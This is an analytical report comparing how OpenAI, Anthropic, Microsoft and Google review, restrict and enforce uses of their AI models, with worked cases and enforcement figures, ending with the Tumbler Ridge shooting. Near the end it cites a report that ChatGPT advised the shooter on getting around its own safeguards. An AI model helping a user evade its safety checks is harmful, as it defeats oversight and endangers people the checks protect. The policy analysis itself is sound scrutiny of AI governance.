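OpenAI used to review customers' applications before they went into use, and the changelog for its usage policies records how this ended. In March 2021 the company added detailed case-by-case requirements. By that November its guidelines listed uses it would "almost always" approve and uses it disallowed, and in March 2022 it reorganised them under the name "App Review". In October 2022 it let developers go ahead once they had submitted an application, without waiting for approval, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, two weeks after that change and three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it dropped the registration requirement and said it would instead look for violations by automated and manual methods.

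In 2021 the recruiting firm would have had to describe its assistant to OpenAI and get approval before selling it. From November 2022 it could have started selling without approval, and OpenAI would have had to notice the tracking. A good argument for the change is that prior approval delays every harmless application to catch a few bad ones, and a developer with bad intentions will probably give a misleading description anyway. But a company that only monitors loses the chance to ask for changes before anyone gets hurt, and asking for such changes was the most useful part of Microsoft's review of the radiology tool.

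The November 2026 policy requires prior approval for law enforcement, intelligence and national security purposes, and for platforms that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI may also grant a named partner an exception if it considers the use beneficial to society and the safeguards appropriate. Exceptions are not limited to governments, so the rifle manufacturer from the previous section could apply for one. It would have trouble judging its chances, because the policy allows exceptions to "certain restrictions" without listing them.

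Government agencies have more guidance. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but an alliance is not enough. The company also considers how democratic the country is, how well its laws protect individual rights, whether anyone supervises the agency, and the risks of the particular project. Even if an agency is eligible, each use must still respect the company's limits on matters such as mass domestic surveillance. Systems for selecting military targets need extra scrutiny. Reviewers should consider how close such a system comes to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

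OpenAI promises a "set process" for applying these principles. It expects the resulting recommendations to set precedents that build into a body of "case law" over time, as in a common law system. It will share these precedents within the company as far as legal and security obligations allow.

OpenAI's process is less accountable than the comparison with common law suggests. Courts usually publish their important judgments, so later litigants can cite them and higher courts can correct them. OpenAI has promised to share its precedents only with its own staff, so an agency it turned down could not point to a similar project that OpenAI had approved for someone else. The principles also don't specify who makes the recommendations or who may reject them.

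Even private precedent has some value, since it makes it harder to decide the same question differently for large and small customers. Classified work requires some secrecy, but OpenAI could still publish summaries with the sensitive details removed, as some courts do.

### Anthropic's exception for governments

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, covers only government customers. It allows contracts that tailor the use restrictions to a customer's public mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

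Its only example is lawful foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. An analyst at one of these agencies might then be able to use Claude to work out a foreign official's routine from public posts, which the public policy forbids without the official's consent. The agencies still may not use Claude for domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. The exception would not let an agency follow Ruth Adler if she lived in its own country.

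Anthropic lists five considerations:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed use
- what legal authorities the agency has
- how willing the agency is to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

The last of these is close to OpenAI's questions about supervision. Both companies treat oversight of a customer by courts and legislatures as a reason to relax their own rules, so their exceptions depend partly on that oversight already working. The companies have to judge for themselves whether it does, and Anthropic does not say who makes this judgement.

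The 2025 text also limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's framework for deciding how much protection a model needs. A trusted agency could therefore get an exception for one model but not for a more dangerous one.

### Google and the drone swarm

In early 2026 the Pentagon was running a $100 million contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported in April that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records its journalists had seen.

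Google officially gave a different reason, a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Both explanations could be true. A review came before the withdrawal, but that doesn't prove it caused the withdrawal.

If ethics did decide the matter, the principle has to be inferred. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* concludes that Google will supply general-purpose models for classified military work, as it agreed to do that April, but will not build a specific weapon. That fits what is known of the contest, in which the Pentagon wanted software that would directly affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of systems such as drones, as quoted in SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's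 Drone Swarms*. But Google had removed the most obvious written basis for such a distinction in February 2025, when it deleted the weapons exclusion from its AI principles.

Little else is public about the review, including who carried it out and whether they could block the project or only advise against it. Whenever it began, the review did not stop Google from entering the contest. Microsoft, by comparison, sent Copilot for Security to its Sensitive Uses team early in the product's development, when changing plans was presumably easier.

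Anthropic had also submitted a proposal to the contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic's use policy forbids customers from designing weapons but does not bind the company itself, so the bid did not necessarily break a published rule. The bid would probably have surprised a customer who read the policy as a statement of what Anthropic considers acceptable.

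### The four procedures compared

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (drone contest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Three triggers for a review | Four factors for exceptions, and longer principles for security work | Five considerations, for governments only | None published |
| Reviewers' independence from sales | Separate office; sales executives sit on a senior council | Reviewers not named | Reviewers not named | Reviewers not named |
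| Reasons given | To the customer in the police case; to the public in chosen case studies | No stated duty to give them | One published example of a permitted use | Official reason makes no mention of the ethics review |
| Precedent | Reviewers consult past cases | "Case law", shared inside the company | None described | None described |
| Appeal | None described | Against mistaken enforcement; none described for a refused exception | None described for a refused exception | None described |

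Written criteria only partly determine the decision. Microsoft's triggers determine which projects get reviewed, but not which ones should pass. OpenAI and Anthropic list factors without weighting them, so two reviewers could apply the same list to the same agency and disagree. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a precise rule written in 2021 would hardly have covered AI agents that send emails. But vaguer criteria also make the result depend more on who the reviewers are.

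Only Microsoft has made public where its reviewers sit in the company. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* assigns the reviews to the Office of Responsible AI, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the company's AI policies. Senior executives supervise the programme through a Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council's members represent every area of the business, including sales, which could put commercial pressure on the reviewers. It could also help the reviewers, since a sales executive who has helped set the rules will find it harder to ignore them. The Sensitive Uses Panel has no announced members from sales, but everyone on it works for Microsoft, which would earn money from the uses it approves.

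Microsoft also makes the most developed use of precedent. Its reviewers consult earlier decisions and turn patterns across cases into general guidance. In 2023, for example, they noticed that chatbots sometimes gave plausible but false answers about people. A chatbot for questions about workplace benefits might comment on an employee's performance, although it had no information about it. The remedies included restricting the questions a chatbot would answer and isolating private data. In 2024 the team drafted early guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents. Product teams can learn from this guidance before they submit anything, but customers outside the company mostly can't.

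Reasons matter most to applicants whose requests are refused. The police agency heard why Microsoft objected to the traffic stops, so it could have made a different proposal or argued that Microsoft had misjudged the technology. An agency that is refused without explanation can do neither. OpenAI's appeals are for mistakes in enforcement, and refusing an exception is not such a mistake. A company that is refused one can ask again or buy from another vendor.

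The people a use affects have even less recourse. In the published accounts of these procedures, they have no right to a hearing. The motorists in the traffic-stop case took no part in it, although the decision favored them. If Microsoft's reviewers had approved the recruiting firm's tracker with a few conditions, Ruth Adler would not have known there was a decision to contest.

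## How do the rules apply to borderline requests?

Most borderline requests never reach a review team. If an insurer's software sends an AI model 10,000 claims overnight, nobody at the vendor reads them before the model responds. The published rules therefore have to separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, and a flat ban often does this badly. For example, a ban on probing computer networks would also stop the people whose job is to secure those networks.

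Vendors have three main options for borderline requests: exempting an activity such as satire from a ban, allowing a use under certain conditions, or loosening a model's safeguards for verified customers.

### Exemptions for research, journalism and satire

Most exemptions in Anthropic's policy apply to only one part of it. The rule against impersonation allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", so a comedian can have Claude write an absurd speech for a real prime minister as long as the audience knows it is a joke. The section on hacking exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised. As noted earlier, the exemption for journalism is much weaker.

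These exemptions don't apply to other sections. The section on weapons has no exemption for research, and one clause forbids modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize their lethality". A laboratory that weakens a virus to make a vaccine is adjusting the virus's lethality. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban vaccines, but to argue that its work is allowed, the laboratory would have to rely on the section's title, which refers only to weapons.

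OpenAI has fewer exemptions and relies more on narrow bans. It has no general exemption for journalism or satire, but it forbids using a person's likeness without consent only "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which leaves room for obvious parody.

### Conditions on high-risk uses

A high-risk use is one that the vendor permits only under conditions. Anthropic's conditions apply to recommendations about individuals in eleven areas.

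| Area | Recommendations covered |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, liability or specific case; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment and doses; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments or taxes; tax returns |
| Credit | Granting, refusing, pricing or reducing credit; credit scores used for this |
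| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications; eviction and foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening, hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, evaluation and discipline |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, decisive exams, academic misconduct and professional licences |
| Healthcare access | Waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment or care |
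| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amount, suspension and termination |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitral cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

Suppose the recruiting firm from the earlier example stops tracking Ruth Adler and asks Claude to rank her against other applicants for a job. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the ranking before the firm acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one for the work. That person remains responsible for the result. The firm must also tell Adler clearly that it used AI, but it doesn't have to name Claude.

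Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these conditions to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so the firm could then have argued that they didn't cover a ranking only its recruiters saw. The current conditions apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

Several kinds of work remain exempt. Claude can explain what a law says without applying it to someone's circumstances, or help a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given. Staff can use it for internal research and drafts that are not the final recommendation. It can carry out a decision a person has made, or apply a fixed formula that involves no judgement about the individual.

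Anthropic doesn't clearly say what happens when people ask about their own affairs. If the tenant from the earlier example shows Claude her eviction notice and asks what to do, she is seeking legal advice on a specific matter. Read literally, the rule requires a qualified person to review the answer before she sees it, which can't happen in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's narrower rule on licensed advice avoids this problem.

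**Decisions in the person's favour.** Anthropic waives human review for four kinds of decision if the law allows it and the result is "wholly favorable" to the individual:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. Approving a loan or offering someone a job doesn't qualify either. Anthropic doesn't explain these omissions, but plausible reasons are that a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it, and that hiring one applicant usually means rejecting others.

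**Physical equipment.** A separate set of conditions applies when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could do any of the following:

- move through places where people may be
- strike, crush or trap someone
- release dangerous energy or materials
- act on a person's body, as an infusion pump does
- control safety systems such as fire alarms
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public

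A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on variables such as speed, force, temperature and dose must be enforced by the equipment itself or by a controller independent of the model. For example, if Claude tells a warehouse robot to drive at 40 kilometres an hour, the robot's own controller must block the command. The rules exempt household devices if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. They also exempt systems that only monitor equipment, instructions that a qualified person checks before they run, and enclosed laboratory instruments that handle harmless materials.

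OpenAI has a similar but much shorter rule, which forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Such actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's safety, legal rights or ability to get essential services, or "other consequential interests". OpenAI names twelve areas, including employment, insurance, medicine, migration, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but introduces them with "such as", so the rule can cover other areas too.

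The open list lets OpenAI deal with unanticipated harms, but it gives customers less guidance. The rule doesn't specify who should review an action, what training they need, or whether the review must happen before the action. It has no exemption for favourable decisions and doesn't require the customer to tell the affected person about the AI. If the recruiting firm used an OpenAI model to rank Adler, the reviewer could arguably be a temp with no hiring experience, and the rule would not entitle Adler to know that a model had ranked her.

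### Verified access

Vendors' automatic safeguards block some dual-use requests that their policies allow. A verified-access programme removes some of those blocks for approved customers, but they must still follow the use policy. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the policy applies in full, and OpenAI has the same rule for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme.

| Programme | Who may apply | Work it supports |
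|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and developing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
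| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, with access to specialised models |

An individual applying to Anthropic needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must document its security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or an edited test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

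OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid account, a physical security key and a verified identity. It also considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Some of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their ordinary safeguards under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI requires separate approval for its most advanced specialised cyber model, even within Daybreak Red.

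The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that the company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Government teams may still apply.

Even approved users, at every tier, are forbidden by Anthropic to request mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working) or anything with a stated malicious intent. The rule on denial-of-service attacks is stricter than the Usage Policy, which exempts authorised testing from its whole section on hacking, including the ban on those attacks. A bank that floods its own website to test it could therefore comply with the policy but break the programme's rules.

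Neither company automatically lets approved customers pass on their access. Anthropic can separately approve a security firm to deliver finished work to clients, and OpenAI directs firms with external products to a partner programme. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data so it can monitor misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. Verification alone can't guarantee good conduct, because an approved tester can turn malicious or lose control of an account.

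#### Biology and the life sciences

Anthropic has sold the same model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the general version, Claude Fable 5.1, answers questions about medicine and elementary biology but sends those about life sciences research and development to the company's Opus models. The other version, Claude Mythos 5.1, has safeguards suited to professional research, and life scientists can use it through the Life Sciences Verification Program. All safeguards in other fields stay in place.

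These restrictions affect a lot of legitimate science. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries because of their dual-use risks. Anthropic developed the verification programme with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could get it, so a vaccine researcher in Lyon would have had to wait, however good her credentials. Anthropic planned to add other organisations, including foreign partners.

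OpenAI offers specialised models to approved companies and to laboratories at US universities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, both for internal work only. The Discovery tier covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with closer monitoring. The Research tier covers frontier biology and requires further approval.

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology have another route. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Under the terms, the organisation must have controls against insider misuse, name a person to oversee access, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. Unlike Daybreak Blue, this programme is for organisations, so a biologist working alone would need an institution to apply.

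### Four cases

**A security tester examines her employer's network.** Anthropic's policy allows this if she has "the authorization of the system owner". Even as an employee, she needs permission from someone entitled to give it, and that permission doesn't cover a supplier's server connected to the network. OpenAI's usage policy forbids the "compromise, or breach of another's system" and doesn't mention permission. Its Daybreak terms are clearer. They prohibit dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization", or beyond the authorisation granted.

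The model may still refuse the tester's request. She could apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue herself, but a full break-in test belongs in the higher tiers, and her employer has to apply for those. If the employer hires an outside firm, Anthropic requires that firm to join the programme and get approval for client work. OpenAI's terms are less clear. They allow a user to test systems she doesn't own if she has explicit permission, but they forbid "customer-facing workflows". A consultant who tests a client's network without giving the client access to the model could argue that the client's permission is enough, but OpenAI could argue that her work is a customer-facing workflow.

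**An insurer automates its claims.** A homeowner claims $4,000 for water damage. If Claude recommends paying all of it, the insurer can pay without human review, because Anthropic's exemption covers "paying an insurance claim". If Claude recommends $3,000, a qualified person must review the recommendation first, because a "reduced amount" is not wholly favourable.

The policy's excess, the part of a loss that the customer has agreed to bear, makes this harder. Suppose the excess is $500 and Claude recommends $3,500, which is everything the insurer owes. The homeowner receives less than she claimed but has lost nothing she was entitled to, and Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a reduced amount. Subtracting $500 follows a fixed formula and needs no review by itself, but deciding that the policy covers the damage involves judgement, so a cautious insurer would have someone check.

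The homeowner should probably be told about the AI even if she gets the full $4,000, since Anthropic waives only the review. But Anthropic adds that legal obligations "such as disclosure may still apply", which could suggest that its own disclosure rule no longer applies.

Read literally, OpenAI's rule requires human review of both payments, because insurance is on its list and a payment of $4,000 could "materially affect" someone's interests for better or worse. OpenAI sets no threshold to exclude low-stakes claims, such as $30 for a lost umbrella, and does not say whether an employee may approve 500 payments with one click.

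Anthropic's approach seems better here. It gets money to people with straightforward claims faster and leaves reviewers more time for the rest. It also gives the insurer a small incentive to pay in full, since reducing a payment takes staff time.

**A volunteer produces campaign leaflets.** Anthropic used to forbid all campaign content but relaxed the rule in 2025, after users complained that it obstructed policy research and political writing. The volunteer can now have Claude write a leaflet for her candidate, but she may not include "false or misleading information" about candidates or policies, or "intentionally conceal" who sponsored it. "Misleading" is difficult to apply, and Anthropic provides no test for telling hard campaigning from deception. For example, a leaflet that blames the mayor for a rise in burglaries might be accurate about the figures but unfair about the cause.

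OpenAI forbids "political campaigning" altogether, but defines it narrowly. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, as of September 2026, covers "scaled campaign messaging" that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to volunteers as well as official campaigns. Our volunteer may use ChatGPT to plan her delivery route, edit a speech, or think of slogans for someone to deliver. A leaflet for 5,000 homes is almost certainly scaled messaging, though twenty copies for her own street might not be. OpenAI doesn't say how many copies count as scaled, and its examples include emails, texts, posts and advertisements but not leaflets.

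She also can't fix the problem by checking the text herself, because OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to particular groups "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI says it limits campaign uses because the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. That is a reasonable argument against a campaign that generates a million personal messages, but a weaker one against a single volunteer's leaflet, which she could lawfully write by hand. However, OpenAI's rule is easier to apply without taking sides, because nobody has to decide whether the claim about burglaries is misleading.

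Suppose police officers want Claude to summarise 40 burglary files and then recommend which suspects to investigate. Anthropic's policy rules out the recommendation because it forbids using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement, including decisions to investigate. This applies even if a detective makes the final decision, because Claude would still have suggested whom to investigate.

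The summaries are harder to classify. Anthropic exempts "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts", but "legal" might apply only to "research" or to both "research" and "analysis". If it applies to both, a summary of witness statements may not count. Anthropic also forbids tracking people without consent through "analysis of previously collected data", and its examples include monitoring in police investigations. A plain summary of a burglary report seems acceptable, but a timeline of a suspect's movements from phone records probably isn't. Ranking the files by strength of evidence comes close to suggesting whom to investigate. A police force that wants to do more could try to negotiate its own terms under Anthropic's exception for governments.

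OpenAI requires the police force to get "review and approval" for both the summaries and the recommendations, and might then allow the recommendations. Its national security principles rule out automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention, but they don't rule out investigations. The usage policy also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. A model that ranks suspects by fingerprints and witness statements might therefore be allowed if a detective makes the decision. The principles don't specify whether choosing whom to investigate is itself a high-stakes decision.

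### Does human review work?

Critics object that human review can become a formality. A claims handler with 200 recommendations to check in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the model is usually right, she may stop looking for mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The company can then point to a human reviewer even though the model is effectively making the decisions.

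OpenAI warns in its principles for government work that reviewers "may defer to system outputs", lack time to assess them, or be unable to understand and intervene in what the system does. It therefore promises to consider whether people can exercise real judgement, as well as whether someone is nominally in charge. Its general rule for insurers and employers does not include this test.

These requirements may also exist to limit the vendor's liability. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson read OpenAI's 2025 rule on professional advice as essentially that, since the model would go on answering the same questions. A review requirement does move responsibility towards the customer, but that doesn't make it useless, because a professional who may lose her licence over a bad decision has a strong reason to check the output carefully.

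Anthropic's wording addresses part of the objection. A reviewer must be competent and able to change the result, so an untrained clerk who can only click "approve" wouldn't qualify. The word "meaningfully" presumably also rules out an impossible workload, but Anthropic sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases.

As with Microsoft's radiology tool, agreement rates alone can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time. One who catches 40 of the errors and changes nothing else agrees 96% of the time. These rates look almost the same on a manager's dashboard, even though the second reviewer spared 40 people a wrong decision.

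An insurer could learn more by mixing some deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. It could also have reviewers decide a sample of claims before seeing the model's answer, then compare the results. This would show whether people do better without the model, which matters because unaided claims handlers make mistakes too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires its customers to run such tests or report how often reviewers overrule the model.

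The vendors don't rely on human review everywhere. Anthropic won't let Claude suggest an arrest even if an officer makes the decision, and OpenAI bans tailored campaign messages even if a person has checked them. For machinery, Anthropic requires limits that work even if the supervisor isn't watching, but it has no equivalent requirement for rejected job applications. Ruth Adler would learn that AI had helped rank her, but Anthropic's policy gives her no right to an explanation or a second review.

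## How are the rules enforced, and what is known about the results?

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a woman's weekday routine, then how to get into her building unseen, and then writes that she will be sorry. OpenAI forbids threats and harassment, so the user has broken its use policy. But OpenAI can act only after it finds those three messages among everything else people typed that day.

### From a flag to a ban

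OpenAI uses software to check what users write and how they behave, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Some of this software consists of classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and the company can run several on one conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm.

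Vendors have a more exact method for detecting images of child abuse that investigators already know about. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) describes how the company calculates a "perceptual hash" of each image a user sends. The hash is a short code that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. Software compares it with a database from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States and passes them to the police.

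A database can't determine whether "she will be sorry" is a threat or a line from a novel, so OpenAI sends flagged conversations to trained staff, who read them in context and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The staff may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic can also warn or suspend a user. Both companies let banned users appeal, and each company decides its own appeals.

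In a few cases, where there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates in more depth using structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In some cases of distress it may alert a teenager's parents, and in April it was about to let adults name someone to be alerted. OpenAI doesn't mention warning the target of a threat, so Adler would probably hear about this threat only if the police told her.

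### Why a small error rate is still a problem

Real threats are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people. In a hypothetical example, a vendor has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people making threats. Its software flags 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then confirm 90% of the real threats that were flagged and clear 95% of the innocent users who were flagged.

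| | People making threats | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by software | 900 | 9,999 |
| Banned after human review | 810 | about 500 |

The software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users, yet only 8% of the accounts it flags belong to someone making threats. A vendor that automatically banned every flagged account would ban eleven innocent people for each person making threats. Human review helps a great deal, but more than a third of the banned users are still innocent, and 190 people making threats keep their accounts. Requiring stronger evidence before acting would protect more innocent users but miss more threats.

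Mistakes do more harm as sanctions become more severe, which is a good argument for graduated sanctions. A mistaken warning annoys a user briefly, so a vendor can send one on fairly weak evidence. A mistaken ban can make someone lose months of saved work, and a mistaken report may bring armed police to their home.

### What vendors publish

Anthropic publishes totals of bans, appeals and reversals every six months on its Transparency Hub. The latest figures below come from Anthropic (2026), and the figures for 2024 and early 2025 come from older editions of the page, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2025). The figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a copy of Anthropic's data on the campaign site No AI Lockout.

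| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, and the share of successful appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at admitting them. The total doesn't show how many people broke the use policy. In August 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but the 2026 edition also mentions the terms of service and the list of countries where Claude is available. The 11.4 million bans could include 500 accounts that one person opened to send spam, as well as the account of someone who logged in from an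 unsupported country.

The number of wrongful bans is just as uncertain. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Assuming the rest were wrongly banned at the same rate gives a total of about 1.2 million, which is probably much too high because innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish enforcement data for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires it. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that these data count a warning as a suspension of service, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Adding up the "suspensions" would therefore overestimate how many people lost access.

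The companies' worldwide figures on child abuse are easier to compare. From January to June 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. OpenAI's higher total could reflect more users, more abuse per user or better detection. OpenAI also noted in an earlier report that it may file several reports about one user or one image, so its total isn't a count of offenders.

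Vendors also publish threat reports, which describe particular cases of misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort. Google and Microsoft publish similar reports. These reports help show how people misuse AI, and Anthropic drew on such cases when it rewrote its rules on deception. But vendors choose which cases to describe, and a more careful operator would have revealed less by keeping internal reports out of the chatbot.

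None of these publications shows how many violations the vendor missed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or a lower threshold for acting. Staff could estimate the number of missed violations by reading a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. In the hypothetical example above, they would have to check about 100,000 accounts on average to find one of the 100 people making threats whom the software missed, which would be slow and would invade the privacy of many innocent people. The vendor could instead plant test violations and count how many the system catches, which would take less work.

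### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

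OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, the company's vice president of global policy described how it handled the case (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not tell them because it found no "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for a referral required.

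Others dispute how the company reached that decision. According to press reports summarised by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that management refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested that claim.

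The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

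OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

In her letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A case can now qualify for referral to the police even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

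O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started consulting experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of this work began before the shooting. She didn't say whether anyone had reviewed old bans under the new criteria. If the company had already loosened the criteria by the winter, a review might have found Van Rootselaar's account before the shooting.

The remedy depends on whose account of June 2025 is right. If the reviewers applied the threshold correctly, it was too strict, and the new criteria address that. If the reviewers recommended a referral and managers overruled them, looser criteria may not help, because managers could overrule the next recommendation too. OpenAI would then need a rule on who makes the final decision, and perhaps a requirement to record the reasons for rejecting a referral.

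The chat logs could help show how alarming the conversations were, but OpenAI has resisted disclosing them and refused to give them to the provincial government. In October it asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about its policies and its products' interactions with the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). It has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Global News also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards, which, if true, would mean that the model failed as well as the referral process.

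### When should a vendor call the police?

British Columbia argues that one telephone call could have prevented the killings. Nobody can know that, but a call would have given the information to the police, who can visit a person and find out whether they have access to guns or a history of violence. OpenAI itself could only close the account, which protected its service but did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. A ban may make matters worse, since the vendor can no longer see what the person is planning.

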